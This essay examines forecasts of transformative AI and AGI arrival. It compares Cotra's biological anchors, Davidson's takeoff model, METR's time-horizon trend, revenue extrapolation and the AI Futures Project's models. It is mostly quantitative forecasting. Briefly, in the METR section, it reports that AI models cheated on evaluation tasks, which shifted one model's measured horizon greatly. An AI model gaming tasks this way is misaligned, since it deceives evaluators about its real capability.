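Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared her assumptions with what actually happened in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He used estimates by Epoch AI that John Crox had collected in a 2025 review of Davidson's model, and they put the growth in effective compute at 10.7 times a year. At that rate each factor of ten takes slightly less than a year:

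| Required FLOP, 2020 algorithms | Date at 2.5× a year | Date at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ (lifetime anchor) | 2033 | 2025 |
| 10³⁴ | 2048 | 2031 |
| 10³⁵ | 2050 | 2032 |
| 10³⁶ | 2053 | 2033 |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution anchor) | 2065 | 2037 |

A tenfold error in estimating the computing power required moves the forecast date by two and a half years at the slow growth rate and by one year at the fast rate. The growth rate matters much more, since for a requirement of 10³⁵ the fast rate gives a date 18 years earlier than the slow rate.

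In the table, Cotra's weights add up to half somewhere in the medium-horizon anchor, at perhaps 10³⁵ or 10³⁶ FLOP. If the effective compute of the largest training run grows 10.7-fold a year, it reaches that level in 2032 or 2033. So this growth rate can raise the framework's probability of transformative AI by 2031 from 10% to not far from 50%, even if all the anchors but the lifetime anchor stay the same. The lifetime anchor had only 5% of the weight, and it would have to be dropped because effective compute passed 10²⁸ FLOP around 2025 and the world's economy didn't transform.

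### The input that was wrong

Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's estimate corresponds to an improvement of about 30% a year, while the later figure is 200%, or a tripling each year. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by 14 and the second by 59,000.

Cotra's main source was the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, halved about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers had been working directly on this narrow, well-defined test, and they can't do the same for transformative AI, since no such system exists yet. Her argument was reasonable, but she should have chosen a faster rate, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while researchers at the frontier of AI still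 had many. Astral Codex Ten reports that later research found measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any of the other three main parts of her model. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this admission at the time and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. His main objection was that the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, would continue. That objection turned out not to matter much, but he was right that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also expected faster algorithmic progress. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for algorithmic efficiency and the price of compute.

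Hobbhahn's criticism is the most useful for judging the probabilities. Cotra gave a range of many orders of magnitude for the computing power required, but she didn't allow for comparable uncertainty in how fast the world would approach it. A forecaster who had allowed for growth of anywhere from 2 to 12 times a year would have given transformative AI much more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, even with a median still in the 2040s.

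Alexander finds that Cotra forecast spending and prices well. But she ignored the length of training runs, which also grew. He says that she and Davidson expected growth of 3.6 times a year, whereas multiplying Cotra's trends gives 2.5. Crox also gives 2.5 for Davidson's original settings. Which figure is used affects how large the mistake looks, since growth of 3.6 times a year would lead to 10³⁵ FLOP by about 2042 instead of 2050.

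The corrected growth rate still assumes that algorithms will keep improving threefold a year without reaching a limit. Cotra capped their total gain at about a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor. At three times a year, algorithms would reach that cap in a little over six years, by 2026. If her cap were right, only physical compute would keep growing after that, at 3.6 times a year, and the date for 10³⁵ FLOP would move from 2032 to 2036. Nobody knows where such a cap lies, or whether there is one low enough to matter.

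### Does the brain tell us anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the whole approach is a mistake. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) consists of imaginary conversations in which he argues with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others who based their dates on biology. He argues that brains and computer programs use resources so differently that nobody can infer how much one needs from how much the other uses. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers run on 20 watts. He thinks someone who knew how to build an AGI could calculate how much compute the design needs, but that biology can't supply the number without that knowledge, and that averaging six anchors doesn't help if none of them is relevant.

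In the essay, Open Philanthropy's character replies that the estimate can still serve as a soft upper limit. Researchers might discover a method that needs less computing power than scaling up the algorithms of 2020, but they would be unlikely to choose one that needs more. Yudkowsky answers that biology had not limited the estimates before, since Open Philanthropy's own requirement was about ten trillion times the single brain that earlier forecasters had used. He still expected AGI well before 2050, because if existing methods would only succeed that late, people would probably find better ones first. In his 2022 essay on the dispute, Alexander grudgingly adds a partly biological version of this argument. The computing power needed for training should lie somewhere between that of evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and that of childhood, in which a capable learner learns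 as much as possible from its experience. New methods should bring AI training closer to childhood, and so reduce the computing power it needs.

Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms of the report he has heard, but still finds its method useful for setting limits on AI timelines. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that even if the details are wrong, AI developers will probably reach some of the report's more extreme milestones this century, which strongly suggests that transformative AI is feasible.

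I think Karnofsky's defence works for forecasts about the century.

If enough computing power to repeat all of evolution would be affordable by 2065 or even 2100, then transformative AI before 2100 looks likely on almost any anchor. But an upper limit on the computing power required does little to show whether transformative AI will arrive by a date as near as 2031. That depends on whether the true requirement is at the low end or in the middle of the range.

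In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander gives Cotra and Yudkowsky each part of the credit. Cotra had bet that progress would stay smooth and measurable, and it mostly did. Yudkowsky had expected that existing methods would either succeed early or be replaced by new ones, and the first seems to be happening. Alexander doesn't see a new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. The closest candidate is models that use more compute to reason before they answer, which arrived in 2024, but Alexander considers this change too small to count. That is debatable, because Cotra's model counts only the compute used in training and can't account for gains from compute used afterwards.

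Alexander also defends the anchors by pointing out that the forecast barely changes if one drops all of them except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. The extreme anchors therefore roughly cancel out, but the middle one could still be wrong, and nobody will know whether it is until transformative AI arrives.

Daniel Kokotajlo went through Cotra's spreadsheet, replaced the inputs he disagreed with and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, Kokotajlo didn't just admit that he had started with an intuition and then chosen inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

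### Estimating the requirement without the brain

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) estimates how much compute it would take to train a language model whose writing an expert judge could not tell apart from a human's, over a passage as long as, say, a scientific paper. A model that can do this could presumably also do the work of writing the paper. The estimate doesn't rely on a comparison with biology.

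Forecasters can calculate an answer from scaling laws, which split a model's error in predicting text into a part that no model can remove, because text is partly random, and a part that shrinks with more training. The second part measures how much evidence each word gives the judge, on average, that a machine is writing. If it falls to a tenth, the judge needs a passage ten times as long to reach the same confidence. In the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022, this part of the error is roughly inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.154. Keeping the judge equally unsure over a passage ten times as long therefore requires 10^(1/0.154), or about three million, times as much compute.

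The length of the passage replaces Cotra's horizon, and the forecaster still has to choose it. With growth of 10.7 times a year, a tenfold change in length moves the date by more than six years. Epoch treats the result as an upper limit, since an AI could do a scientist's work without imitating a scientist's prose perfectly. The method also extends the scaling law far beyond the training runs used to derive it.

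### Adding the effect of AI on its own development

Cotra assumes that her trends continue at the same pace however capable AI becomes. Davidson's 2023 full takeoff model keeps her probability distribution for how much computing power transformative AI would require, but lets AI speed up its own development. In Astral Codex Ten's description of the model, investors first see impressive demonstrations and pay for larger training runs, and AI then starts to do part of the research on software and chips.

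To model this, Davidson measured partial progress as the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably put the AI to work within a year if they made it a priority. His best guess was that going from 20% of tasks to 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

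If only human investment drives progress, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, and crossing this 10,000-fold gap takes eight years. A more careful treatment of bottlenecks raises this to 12 years. Letting AI do some of the research brings it down to five. When Davidson ran the model many times with different inputs, the median fell to about three years, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The middle 80% of runs ranged from under one year to more than 12.

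According to Open Philanthropy, Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, meaning AI that can readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks. The comparable date from Cotra's model was 2053. Davidson's date is ten years earlier because the model allows for AI's help with research, a higher limit on spending, and the possibility of running huge numbers of copies of a less capable AI. With Davidson's single best guess for each input, instead of the full range, the model gives about 2040, the figure the AI Futures Project quotes. Davidson did not treat data as a separate input and ignored delays between developing an AI and using it.

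The AI Futures Project reports that with newer data the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander attributes Crox's result of 2030 to faster growth in compute and algorithms, but Crox also cut the required compute from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. Faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower compute requirement alone moved it to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028. Crox arrived at 2030 after allowing for growth to slow down and averaging over several scenarios.

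The lower requirement rests on Crox's estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then used Davidson's gap to estimate how much more compute full automation would take. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data, and his range was 1% to 10%. His update therefore replaces a guess about brains with a guess about how much work current AI can do. The new guess concerns AI directly, and people can check it as systems improve.

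Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) calculates how much investors would want to spend on compute given the returns they can expect from automation, whereas Davidson sets the growth of spending largely by hand. GATE also includes the effect of automation on further research. With its median inputs, GATE forecasts AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

| Model | Original central date | With newer inputs |
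|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | About 2050 | 2032 or 2033, by the simplified calculation above |
| Davidson (2023) | 2043, or 2040 with best-guess inputs | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| GATE (2025) | 2034 | – |

The updated dates are close together, but they share much of their evidence. Davidson started from Cotra's requirement, GATE uses the same kind of anchor, and most of the new inputs are based on Epoch's measurements of compute and algorithms. If those measurements overstate how fast algorithms improve, all the dates are too early.

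These forecasts also depend on how long spending can keep growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of compute spending in November 2026 at four times a year for Anthropic and three times for OpenAI, far above the 1.41 times a year that Cotra assumed for single training runs after 2025. Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Five more years of fourfold growth would bring that to about $41 trillion, more than the whole American economy produces, so the growth has to slow before the end of 2031 unless AI has already made the economy much larger. If spending on training stops growing at the end of 2026, but chips keep getting cheaper at Cotra's rate and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute grows about fourfold a year and reaches 10³⁵ FLOP in 2035 instead of 2032.

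## How far can trends in AI capability be extended?

Forecasters who rely on compute have to guess how much compute transformative AI needs. Others avoid this guess by extending a trend in AI capability, but they then have to decide how capable an AI must be to count as transformative. They most often extend the trend in METR's *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

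### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete self-contained tasks as fast as they can. A program can check the results. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, it is a two-hour task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a long task has to be a coherent piece of work, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

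Each AI system attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × log₂(h/t)

β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β at roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An AI with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 65% chance of success on a task half as long and a 35% chance on one twice as long. It would have an 80% chance on a task about a fifth as long as that horizon, or 5.4 hours.

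The horizon measures how difficult tasks are by how long they take people. It doesn't measure how long an AI can work alone, and AI systems usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. An AI's success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

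### The trend so far

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour. Extending that trend gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030.

Growth has been faster since. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Part of the speed-up came from new tasks, because METR's old task set gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

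An increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. That is somewhat slower than one every 3.6 months, though the two readings come from different tasks and aren't strictly comparable.

METR also says that measurement is getting harder. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks couldn't give reliable readings above 16 hours, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks took people that long. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that METR mostly had to estimate how long they would take people. The results also depend on how METR treats cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.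 METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. At 3.6 months per doubling, the lowest and highest are more than 16 months of progress apart.

Some important research work has no checkable answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff judge the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful, although newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few such tasks so far to say how fast models are improving at them.

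### Turning the trend into a date

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Getting from 27 hours to 2,000 takes

log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) ≈ 6.2 doublings

The doublings needed would take about 22 months at 3.6 months each, so AI would reach a one-year horizon around the end of September 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it would reach that horizon in mid-2030. If AI must succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, its present horizon is about one-fifth as long, which adds 2.3 doublings.

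| Required task length | Success rate | Doublings from 27 hours | Date at 3.6 months | Date at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 50% | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 50% | 6.2 | September 2028 | July 2030 |
| One year | 80% | 8.5 | June 2029 | November 2031 |
| Three years | 80% | 10.1 | December 2029 | October 2032 |
| 125 years | 50% | 13.2 | November 2030 | July 2034 |

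Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% matters least, delaying the date by eight months at the fast pace and 16 at the slow one. For a one-year horizon, the choice of doubling time changes the date by almost two years. The required task length can matter most, because forecasters have little basis for choosing it. Raising it from one month to 125 years delays the date by more than three years at the fast pace and six at the slow one.

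A much stricter success rate would matter more. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by a main author of the March 2025 paper, says that some work isn't worth automating below 98% success. On the same curve, AI would reach that rate 6.5 doublings after the 50% date, or almost two years later at the fast pace. But the curve shouldn't be trusted that far, because it has only two parameters and can't be fitted separately at the highest success rates, and measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

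### What horizon counts as AGI?

METR's data don't show which row of the table, if any, amounts to AGI. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes how optimists take the chart as a sign that AGI is imminent while others take it as a sign of imminent catastrophe, although METR measures neither.

According to one argument, an AGI would have an infinite horizon, because it could do any cognitive task that people can do, however long. To reach that, the trend would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. This is a good reason to doubt that the trend will stay exponential forever, but we can't use it to work out when growth would speed up.

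The AI Futures Project picks a finite threshold for the narrower milestone of Automated Coder. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the four-month doubling time he then expected. The change may have been sensible, but it means his sense of how close AI was to automating coding entered the forecast twice, through the measured trend and through the choice of threshold.

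It's unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace someone on a three-year project while getting the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. METR has no tasks in which the AI works with a person over several rounds, so its data can't settle the question.

AGI also has to cover nearly all cognitive work, while METR's main tasks come from software and AI research. In 2025, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on vision, mainly because the models were poor at interpreting images. If that gap hasn't changed, closing it would take another 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. Even at the fast pace, a one-year horizon for such work would arrive between spring and autumn 2030 instead of September 2028. The gap may well have narrowed since 2025, but a forecaster has to measure it rather than assume that results from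 software apply to all cognitive work.

### Are the tasks too clean?

METR compares the people who do its tasks to new hires or freelance contractors, who don't know the project, so an employee who already knows the code would often be much faster. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score, and METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks. The choice of tasks can also exaggerate progress. METR tends to choose tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, and AI companies can train on any task that a program can grade.

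The writer and investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the resulting gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) by comparing estimates based on METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google about work their own staff give to AI. Faisal reports that, at 80% success, the horizon on this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

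If the gap stayed this size, it would delay every extrapolated date by only about a year and a half at the fast pace, because it amounts to 5.0 to 5.4 doublings. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If that continues, METR's doubling time doesn't apply to real work.

His ratios call for caution, partly because the horizons on METR's side of the comparison were inferred from the models' scores on a composite index, not measured by METR. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks were impossible, which could badly distort an 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks were impossible as described, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's average curve, an AI succeeds 94% of the time on tasks about a twenty-fifth as long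 as its 50% horizon, and 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long. The impossible tasks would therefore shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of five, which would explain a large part of the gap but not all of it. Employees may also hand over trickier work as models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. Four months of data is too little to separate these explanations, but Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also finds its models weaker on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

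### Measurement error and the shape of the curve

METR's time horizon estimates have wide error bars. For Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of late 2025, the 95% confidence interval was initially 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* concluded that there wasn't enough data. A METR employee replied that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and give the same exponential trend.

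Even large errors in the measured horizons have a limited effect on forecast dates. If every horizon is ten times too high, the date is 3.3 doublings later, which is one year at the fast pace and about two at the slow one. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR happened to use stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

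The 80% horizon is less certain because people define it differently. It can mean the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it succeeds at 80% of all tasks, including the unusually hard ones. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calculates both. A reply from METR under the paper's LessWrong copy gives figures for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5 of about 110 minutes on the first definition and five on the second, compared with METR's own figure of 42.

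The shape of the curve matters most for distant thresholds. The same analysis fitted three differently shaped curves to the data available before the November update. Their dates for reaching a one-month horizon fell within ten months of one another, between November 2027 and September 2028, while their dates for a 125-year horizon ranged from December 2029 to July 2032.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

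3.6 × (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months

| Change with each doubling | One-year horizon | 125-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% quicker (r = 0.9) | April 2028 | February 2029 | November 2029 |
| No change | September 2028 | November 2030 | Never |
| 10% slower (r = 1.1) | April 2029 | June 2034 | Never |

These small changes in speed would be hard to detect in a few years of noisy data. Between the top and bottom rows, the date for reaching a one-year horizon moves by only about a year, but the date for a 125-year horizon moves by more than five years, and only the top row reaches an infinite horizon. *Time horizon limitations* makes the same point about the AI Futures Project's model, where changing a similar parameter can move the arrival of an Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

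METR prefers a constant doubling time because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity. An S-curve is also a poor choice because growth hasn't visibly slowed, so the data don't indicate where it might level off. This supports extending the exponential for a while, but the trend could change later. Shortages of chips, energy or investment could slow it, while AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up.

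A more specific argument for a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Companies could expand it very quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this share became sizeable. By November, growth had not returned to a doubling time of seven months; the doubling time was 3.6 months.

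### Composite indices

A time horizon depends on the one group of tasks used to measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, instead combines scores on many benchmarks by estimating how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is. It can therefore compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, and track progress after older benchmarks become too easy.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures of capability, including this kind of index, clearly accelerated around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is hard to check. The agreement between the measures is evidence that the acceleration isn't specific to METR's tasks, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because most of the measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

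Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. If four successive models score 1, 2, 3 and 4, progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which keeps the models in the same order but makes progress appear to accelerate. Without an independent reason to prefer one scale, we can't tell from the data whether progress is steady or accelerating.

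Hours of human work are easier to interpret than index points, but this objection partly applies to them too, since a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard. An index also has no natural endpoint. A forecaster can project when a model will score 20 points more than today's best, but needs other evidence to say what that model could do.

### Extending revenue

Revenue avoids the problem of artificial tasks, since customers pay for AI that they find useful. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project took annual revenue of about $20 billion at the leading AI companies, growing 4.1 times a year, and extended it to $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy:

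ln(100 trillion ÷ 20 billion) ÷ ln(4.1) ≈ 6.0 years

If the earlier trend continues, AI revenue reaches $100 trillion a year at the end of 2031. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counted $100 billion in annualized revenue (the current rate of sales multiplied up to a full year) for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026, more than twice what that trend implied for the month. If revenue grows 4.1-fold a year from there, it reaches $100 trillion in June 2031, only about half a year sooner. If it merely doubles each year, it takes until mid-2036. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and if the whole industry could match that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion in mid-2029.

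The AI Futures Project gives some weight to extrapolating AI revenue, but points out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, and that nobody knows what revenue would count as AGI. AI would almost certainly have transformed the economy before its revenue reached $100 trillion. But extrapolating the trend that far assumes that AI will become able to do most of the world's work, which is what the forecast is meant to establish.

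A lower revenue threshold would be easier to reach, but reaching it would be much weaker evidence of AGI. If revenue keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, it will pass $1 trillion in early 2028. That would still be less than 1% of the world economy, and companies could earn that much from coding assistants, search and customer service without having AGI. Revenue might also stay modest even if AI did a large share of the world's work. If several companies sold AGI, or one gave its model away, competition could push prices close to the cost of running it.

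## How does a model of AI-automated research produce a date?

The AI Futures Project builds models that include both AI's help with AI research and the shortages that could slow that research down, which are left out when a capability trend is extended at a constant pace. These models work much like Davidson's full takeoff model, but they use measurements of today's AI, instead of the brain, to estimate how capable an AI has to be.

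### The model behind *AI 2027*

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a *superhuman coder* arrives in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power. A superhuman coder is a somewhat harder target than an Automated Coder (AC). Lifland and Jurkovic estimated its arrival date in two ways.

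The time-horizon method starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years, or 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times 15 minutes, which takes 16.3 doublings. At a constant pace, AI would reach that horizon after 73 months, in April 2031. But Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years, and Nikola Jurkovic's median was only six weeks.

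Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9) months

For 16.3 doublings the total is 37 months, so the horizon reaches ten years in April 2028. The total cannot exceed 45 months however large n is, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

They then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than the public does. Finally, they assumed that AI would speed up the research. With Lifland's median inputs, the finished model gave January 2027 on the accelerating curve, roughly a year and a half earlier than without the speedup, and September 2028 on the constant one, almost three years earlier.

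The benchmarks-and-gaps method started from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems. An S-curve fitted to past scores reached the level of the best humans in 2026, though the forecasters used their own, wider ranges in the simulation. They then estimated how long AI would need to go from that level to replacing an engineer at a leading company. Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace: 18 for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests, 1.4 for handling several projects at once, 1.7 for specialist skills, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. The medians from two forecasters at the company FutureSearch add up to about 75 months. Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for task length and cost than for the other gaps, which they estimated much less rigorously.

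| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Final forecast, after judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal went through the model's code and published a long critique. Among other things, titotal objected to the accelerating curve, on which the date of an infinite horizon depends only on the first doubling time and on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. So even an AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of human work in March 2025 would have an infinite horizon by the end of 2028.

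The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who believes in such a curve should also assume that a much weaker AI improves more slowly, which shifts the whole curve to a later date. This answers the objection about nanoseconds, but the date when the curve shoots up still depends on two uncertain numbers: the first doubling time and how much quicker each doubling is than the last. The forecasters' range for the first doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the infinite horizon anywhere from April 2027 to September 2032. The original model fixed the speed-up at 10% per doubling, with no uncertainty, but changing it to 8% moves the central date from December 2028 to November 2029.

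A second argument, besides the one that very capable AI must eventually have an infinite horizon, is that later doublings should be easier because planning carries over from one long task to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning and noticing mistakes. Lifland tried to estimate the effect by guessing how hard various jumps are, without checking what his guesses implied for the model. They implied that each doubling gets about 7% quicker between hours and weeks, and 30% quicker between weeks and years. He doesn't consider this strong evidence, and the pattern is still untested on tasks that take people years.

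titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI assistance had made research slower in earlier years than it would have been with no AI at all, which the authors didn't believe. The cause was a bug. They put the speedup from AI at 1.1 times in early 2025 and 8.5 times for a superhuman coder, and they had meant to interpolate the part above 1:

intended halfway value: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

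value in the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Fixing this bug moved the median nine months later. Combined with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few from the AI Futures Project itself, the fix moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve fits METR's older data better, but the project admits that this was largely luck, since nobody had checked the fit before publication.

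The two sides still disagree about whether people should base life decisions on such a model. titotal thinks they shouldn't when the model lacks both strong theory and a successful test against data. Lifland replies that people have to decide anyway, and that someone who chooses law school without thinking about AI has in effect assumed that AI won't upend the legal profession soon. People do need some forecast, but that doesn't show that the model gives a good one. Corrections from two outsiders can move its median by more than two years, so the forecast needs a wide range. Lifland's final forecast had one, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050.

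### The AI Futures Model, step by step

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced both methods with a single simulation of the leading AI company. It moves forward in small steps of time and repeats the same loop:

1. Calculate effective compute from the company's training compute and the efficiency of its software. This stands for how capable its AI is.
2. Work out what share of coding tasks AI can do at that level. The share follows an S-curve, and METR's time horizons determine how much effective compute an AC needs.
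3. Add up the coding done by people and AI. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the ones that only people can do hold up the rest. Extra coders also get in each other's way, and 100 times as many are worth about as much as the same coders working ten times as fast.
4. Combine the coding with the computing power available for experiments. A company with unlimited coders still has to wait for its experiments to run.
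5. Multiply by *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model assumes that a top researcher gets almost four times as much out of each experiment as a typical one. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses.
6. Turn this research effort into better software, and start again.

The last step includes diminishing returns, because good ideas get harder to find. If S is the efficiency of the software and R the research effort, then

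yearly growth rate of S = R × S^(−β)

With β = 0.5, a company whose software is 100 times as efficient needs ten times the research effort to keep improving it at the same rate. The *AI 2027* model left this out, so a permanent doubling of research speed would have doubled the growth rate forever. In the new model, the same doubling of research speed doubles the growth rate at first, but the effect fades as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

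Coding drives most of the acceleration until AC arrives. After that, more coding helps less and less because experiments are the bottleneck, and the pace depends on research taste. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. In 38% of his simulations, however, the doublings get faster. This is one reason he is so uncertain about the time from AC to TED-AI.

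To get probabilities, the authors run the loop many times, each time with inputs drawn at random from their ranges.

With median inputs, the new model gave a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the old model's January 2027. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives, partly because of the diminishing returns and the bug. It attributes about one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, the inclusion of experiment compute, and revised inputs, mostly for the time horizon. The difference between the new model and the old model's constant-pace version is 3.25 years. The project says these modelling improvements changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

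### Which inputs rest on data?

The authors write that only some of the inputs are grounded in data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". The important ones fall roughly into these groups:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Growth of computing power and staff | Recent trends, with a judgement about when they slow down |
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | METR's measurements, with a judgement about which period to use |
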